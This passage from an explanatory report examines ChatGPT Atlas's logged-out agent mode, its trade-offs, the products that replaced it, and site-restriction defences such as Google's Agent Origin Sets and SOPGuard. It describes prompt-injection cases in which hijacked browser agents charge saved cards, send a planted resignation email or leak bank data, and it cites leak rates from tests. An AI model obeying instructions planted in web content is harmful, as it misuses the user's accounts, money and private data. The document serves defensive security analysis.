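Keeping the agent logged out of an account also prevents misuse that the designers haven't thought of. Atlas blocked the agent from clicking one button, but the agent was still signed in, and the researchers found another way to use the account. If the agent had been logged out of Amazon, Rufus would have had no saved card to charge.

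## What did the mode cost in usefulness, and would people use it?

Logged-out mode was almost as useful as logged-in mode for tasks that needed only public webpages. But the agent couldn't do tasks inside an account until the user stopped to sign in, and OpenAI had used such tasks to market the browser.

### Which tasks worked without accounts

The mode works best for tasks such as comparing hotels, because booking sites show their prices to any visitor. The user might lose member discounts and minor settings saved in cookies, such as a preferred currency or a delivery postcode.

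Sorting email was the opposite case, since a logged-out agent had no messages to sort. Other tasks fell somewhere in between:

| Task | Without any account | What the user had to open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing hotels or reading reviews | Worked, apart from member prices | Nothing |
| Filling a grocery cart | Often worked, because many shops let guests fill one | Nothing before checkout |
| Ordering with a saved card and address | Did not work | The shop account |
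| Editing a private document | Did not work | The account that stores it |
| Sorting email | Did not work | The whole mailbox |

These entries follow from how the mode worked. Nobody seems to have published a test of how many tasks the agent completed in each mode.

Some requests combined public and private work. One of OpenAI's launch examples was a team brief that drew on new research about competitors and the team's past documents. A careful user could have done the research logged out and then opened the documents in a separate task, but they would have had to plan those stages themselves, and planning is part of what people want an agent to do.

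Atlas's main attraction was that its agent worked where the user already did. OpenAI's launch post described the browser as the place where "all of your work, tools, and context come together". One picture showed a user on Instacart, a grocery delivery service, asking for "the usual beach-day stuff". A logged-out agent could have guessed that this included sunscreen, but it could not have checked past orders to see which one the user usually bought. OpenAI also advertised agent mode as a way to continue tasks the user had started in a tab. Sites often use cookies to keep track of a half-filled cart or an unfinished booking, so logged-out mode would probably have lost some of that work.

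OpenAI kept improving the agent for account work, reporting in February 2026 that it had reduced the agent's "laziness" on tedious jobs such as going through hundreds of emails to extract action items. This request is narrower than the one Stuckey had warned about in October, because the user wants only a list rather than "whatever actions are needed", but the agent still needs access to the whole mailbox.

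### What a single sign-in gave back

When the user approved a sign-in to one site, such as a grocery shop, the agent could use the address, card and order history saved there. The user had to enter a password, and perhaps a login code, and had to be present when the agent reached the sign-in page. Having to be present matters because an agent saves the most time when the user can leave it alone.

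For a shop, this was probably a good trade, because a hijacked agent could not have moved on to the inbox.

Some sign-ins give the agent access to much more than the user intends. A Google account covers Gmail, Drive and Calendar, so a user who signed in to let the agent edit one document would also have given it access to their email. Many other websites accept a Google login, so a hijacked agent might have used it to enter accounts there too, though nobody seems to have demonstrated this in Atlas.

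OpenAI's descriptions of the mode also did not specify how long an approved sign-in lasted. The company promised not to use existing cookies, but that promise did not cover cookies a site issued during the task. Signing out at the end of the task would have been the cautious choice.

### Should users have had to choose?

OpenAI defended leaving the decision to users on the grounds of control and education. Stuckey presented logged-out mode as one of several controls "to help protect yourself", and compared prompt injection to the computer viruses of the early 2000s, arguing that everyone needed to understand responsible use. A practical argument for leaving the choice to users is that they know whether a task needs an account and how bad it would be if a stranger got into that account. Forcing everyone to stay logged out would also have removed much of the reason to use Atlas's agent.

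Willison thought leaving the choice to users was "an unfair burden to place on almost any user". He also drew a different lesson from computer viruses. He argued that the average user never really learned to avoid them, and that the most progress came on phones, where the operating system tightly restricts what software can do. On this view, the safest arrangement protects even people who have never heard of prompt injection.

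Bargury, in notes on Willison's post, called logged-out mode "very cool" but asked whether people would use it "when logged in mode is right there". There seem to be no public figures on how many people used each mode, so the question can't be answered directly. Outsiders' reports about the menu give some reason to share Bargury's doubt.

Zenity Labs found that Atlas kept using the first mode a user picked. Someone who chose logged-in mode to order groceries would therefore give the agent access to all their open accounts the next time they asked it to research a holiday. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also called the logged-in state "a persistent setting". Their account suggests that the agent started without access to the user's accounts, which is safer, but they had to switch to logged-in mode only once.

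A remembered setting could have helped security just as much, by keeping people logged out. But users who had wrongly stayed logged out would soon notice, because the agent would get stuck at a sign-in page. If they had wrongly stayed logged in, the task would succeed with no sign that the agent had unnecessary access to their email. Over time this probably pushed people towards logged-in mode, even if they had meant to be careful.

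Some users may not have meant to start the agent. OpenAI's February 2026 release notes described better automatic switching between chat and agent mode, so that fewer people would get stuck "accidentally sending chat messages into agent mode". Zenity had praised Atlas for making users turn the agent on themselves, whereas in Comet the model decided when to act. But it also argued that security had never gone well when it depended on users' decisions, and advised people to avoid logged-in mode. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommended avoiding agentic browsers altogether for now.

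OpenAI could have kept the choice and changed the default. Atlas might have returned to logged-out mode after every task, or asked permission to use each account separately the first time a task needed it. Regular users would have had to click more with either change, but those who forgot about the setting would have been less exposed.

### What replaced Atlas

OpenAI planned to announce Atlas's retirement on 9 July 2026 and gave users about 30 days to save their data, according to its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. The browser was due to stop working on 9 August, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that it no longer receives updates. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, reported that the closure was part of merging ChatGPT, Atlas and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, into one desktop app. OpenAI's notice did not give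 prompt injection as a reason.

Three products took over the agent's work, and OpenAI's pages on them list no logged-out mode. Users can now get some of that mode's protection through their choice of browser.

The desktop app has a built-in browser that keeps its cookies separate from the user's Chrome profile, so it starts without their Chrome sessions, but people can sign in to websites there. It can also download files, which Atlas's agent could not. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT may suggest switching to Chrome when it could use an account already open there.

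For work on signed-in sites, OpenAI offers a Chrome extension that gives the agent access to the user's sessions on sites such as Gmail, LinkedIn and Salesforce. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* advises using the app's own browser first for public pages that need no sign-in. OpenAI's August 2026 walkthrough, *Using your computer and browser*, likewise assigns research to the built-in browser and signed-in sites to Chrome. Stuckey gave much the same advice for Atlas's two modes.

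The extension is less all-or-nothing than Atlas's logged-in mode. By default, the agent asks before it uses each new website, and the user can allow the site for one chat, allow it permanently or refuse. Users can also switch these questions off, a setting OpenAI labels "Elevated Risk". Asking about each site comes closer to least privilege, but users must make more decisions, and Willison thought OpenAI was already overburdening them.

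The third product, the cloud browser, runs on a remote computer and can keep working after the user's machine is off. At launch it was more restrictive than logged-out mode ever was. In July 2026 it worked only on public pages and could not sign in to websites or complete payments, according to an early version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. On 25 August, OpenAI lifted the ban on signing in.

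In *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, Voorhees (2026) described spending far too much time on websites that require a login, checking analytics and whether sponsors had booked podcast slots. Once signed in, the agent collected and analysed the data well, which Voorhees called "fantastic". Signing in was much harder. The feature did not work at all in Safari on a Mac, some sites blocked the login, and one site made Voorhees solve several visual puzzles on an iPhone to prove that a person was present. One reviewer's experience cannot show what most users want, but it does show the kind of work that an agent limited to public pages cannot do.

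A person can still get something like logged-out mode by using the built-in or cloud browser and never signing in. But Atlas's logged-out mode ignored cookies from earlier browsing, whereas a sign-in to the cloud browser carries over to future tasks until it expires, according to the current version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. Someone who signs in to five sites over a month may have an agent that is signed in to all five during a task that needs none of them. To start clean again, the user has to clear the cookies in the settings.

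### Why hiding a password protects less than withholding a session

The cloud browser keeps usernames and passwords away from the model that runs the task. When the agent reaches a sign-in page, it pauses and shows the user a form. A separate AI model first checks the request for signs of phishing, and the user can inspect the website's address. The username and password then go straight to the cloud browser, and OpenAI says it does not store them.

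This prevents some serious attacks. A hijacked agent cannot reveal a password it has never seen, so the attacker cannot try the same password on the victim's other accounts or use it again after the session ends. The phishing check also addresses a weakness in Atlas's approach, in which a hijacked agent could lead the user to a fake login form.

But once the user has signed in, the agent resumes working in the open account, and a hijacked agent can use that account without learning the password. A login code sent to the user's phone doesn't prevent this, because the user has already entered it. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* made this point the day after the feature arrived. Atlas had the same weakness in logged-in mode.

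The cloud browser still has protections after sign-in. It starts with none of the user's sessions, asks by default before visiting a new site, and is meant to request confirmation before payments and other actions that are hard to undo. The request to visit a new site could alert the user when a hijacked agent tries to reach an attacker's server. But a task that runs while the user's laptop is closed lacks the kind of supervision that Watch Mode was supposed to enforce.

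### Limiting the agent site by site

Logged-out mode avoided these dangers by denying the agent access to the user's accounts. Google and a group of academic researchers have each designed a system that allows access to accounts but restricts where the agent can go or where it can send what it reads.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's design, Agent Origin Sets, in which Chrome would keep two lists of websites for each task. The agent may only read the sites on one list, but may both read and act on the sites on the other. If a user asked it to put the ingredients from a recipe site in a shopping cart, the recipe site could be read-only, the shop would allow clicking and typing, and the user's bank would be on neither list, even if the bank account were open in the same browser.

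When the agent wants to add a site, a separate function decides whether the site is relevant to the task. Google doesn't give this function any webpage content, so an attacker cannot plant instructions for it directly. Chrome can also withhold an unrelated advertisement from the model, even when the advertisement is on a page the agent is allowed to read. The user doesn't have to choose a mode, which addresses part of Willison's complaint.

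The first version kept only the list of sites where the agent could both read and act. This may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in early 2026 that Gemini in Chrome still read frames from other websites. They also thought it was unclear how Chrome judged relevance and how well that judgment would hold up against malicious input. Parker gave no measured success rates. In August 2026, Berschadski's *Future Mode Part 2* still described the approach as a way to keep a compromised agent from acting on unrelated sites where the user is logged in.

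*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents SOPGuard, which controls where information goes after the agent has read it. SOPGuard labels everything the agent reads with the origin it came from. If the agent writes a summary, SOPGuard has the model identify the earlier items it used, and the summary inherits all their labels. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin. If any label names a different origin, SOPGuard pauses the agent, and the user approves or denies the transfer.

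An agent might look up a payment on a banking site and later reply to a Reddit post. If the post contains a hidden request for the account number, the number still carries the bank's label, so the user sees a warning before the agent types it. The warning also appears when the user wants to copy an address from a shop into a message to a friend.

Wang and colleagues built mock webpages containing private information, modelled on sites such as banks, pharmacies and email services. Each agent first handled some of that information for the user, then visited a page with a planted instruction to reveal it. They tested Atlas as well, three times on each of 50 combinations of sites. Their results add up to 99 leaks in 150 runs, including 29 of 30 when the second page was a Google Form. The test shows how often a fairly simple injection worked once the agent held private data, but it doesn't compare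 Atlas's two modes, because the private pages were mock-ups.

The researchers added SOPGuard to BrowserOS, an open-source AI browser, because they could modify its code. Without SOPGuard, BrowserOS running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 leaked data in 3% to 100% of runs with handwritten injections, depending on the combination of sites. With SOPGuard, the rate fell to zero across the benchmark. When the researchers wrote new attacks to confuse the labelling, the best one raised the rate only slightly and needed many more attempts.

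SOPGuard had little effect on usefulness. Across three sets of standard browser tasks and three models, it never lowered the average score by more than 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no difference was statistically significant. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer. SOPGuard also makes extra calls to the model, which cost money, and its labels were less accurate with a smaller model.

Wang and colleagues count a transfer as a violation only if the user has not approved it. Their figure of zero violations therefore shows that SOPGuard caught the leaks in the benchmark, but it doesn't measure how often a hurried person would click "Approve". Atlas had users judge the risk before a task began, whereas SOPGuard prompts them when data is about to move and names the two sites involved. That question is easier to answer, but SOPGuard still relies on the user's attention.

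Both designs would have kept much more of Atlas's usefulness than logged-out mode did, but they do little about harm within a single site. In OpenAI's resignation-letter attack, the agent read the planted email and sent the resignation from the same mailbox, which an agent without access to the mailbox could not have done. Google's list would include the mail site for an email task, and under SOPGuard the text would only be moving from the mail site back to the same site. Chrome has a second model that can veto actions that don't match the user's request, which might stop the letter, but that protection again depends on a model's judgment.
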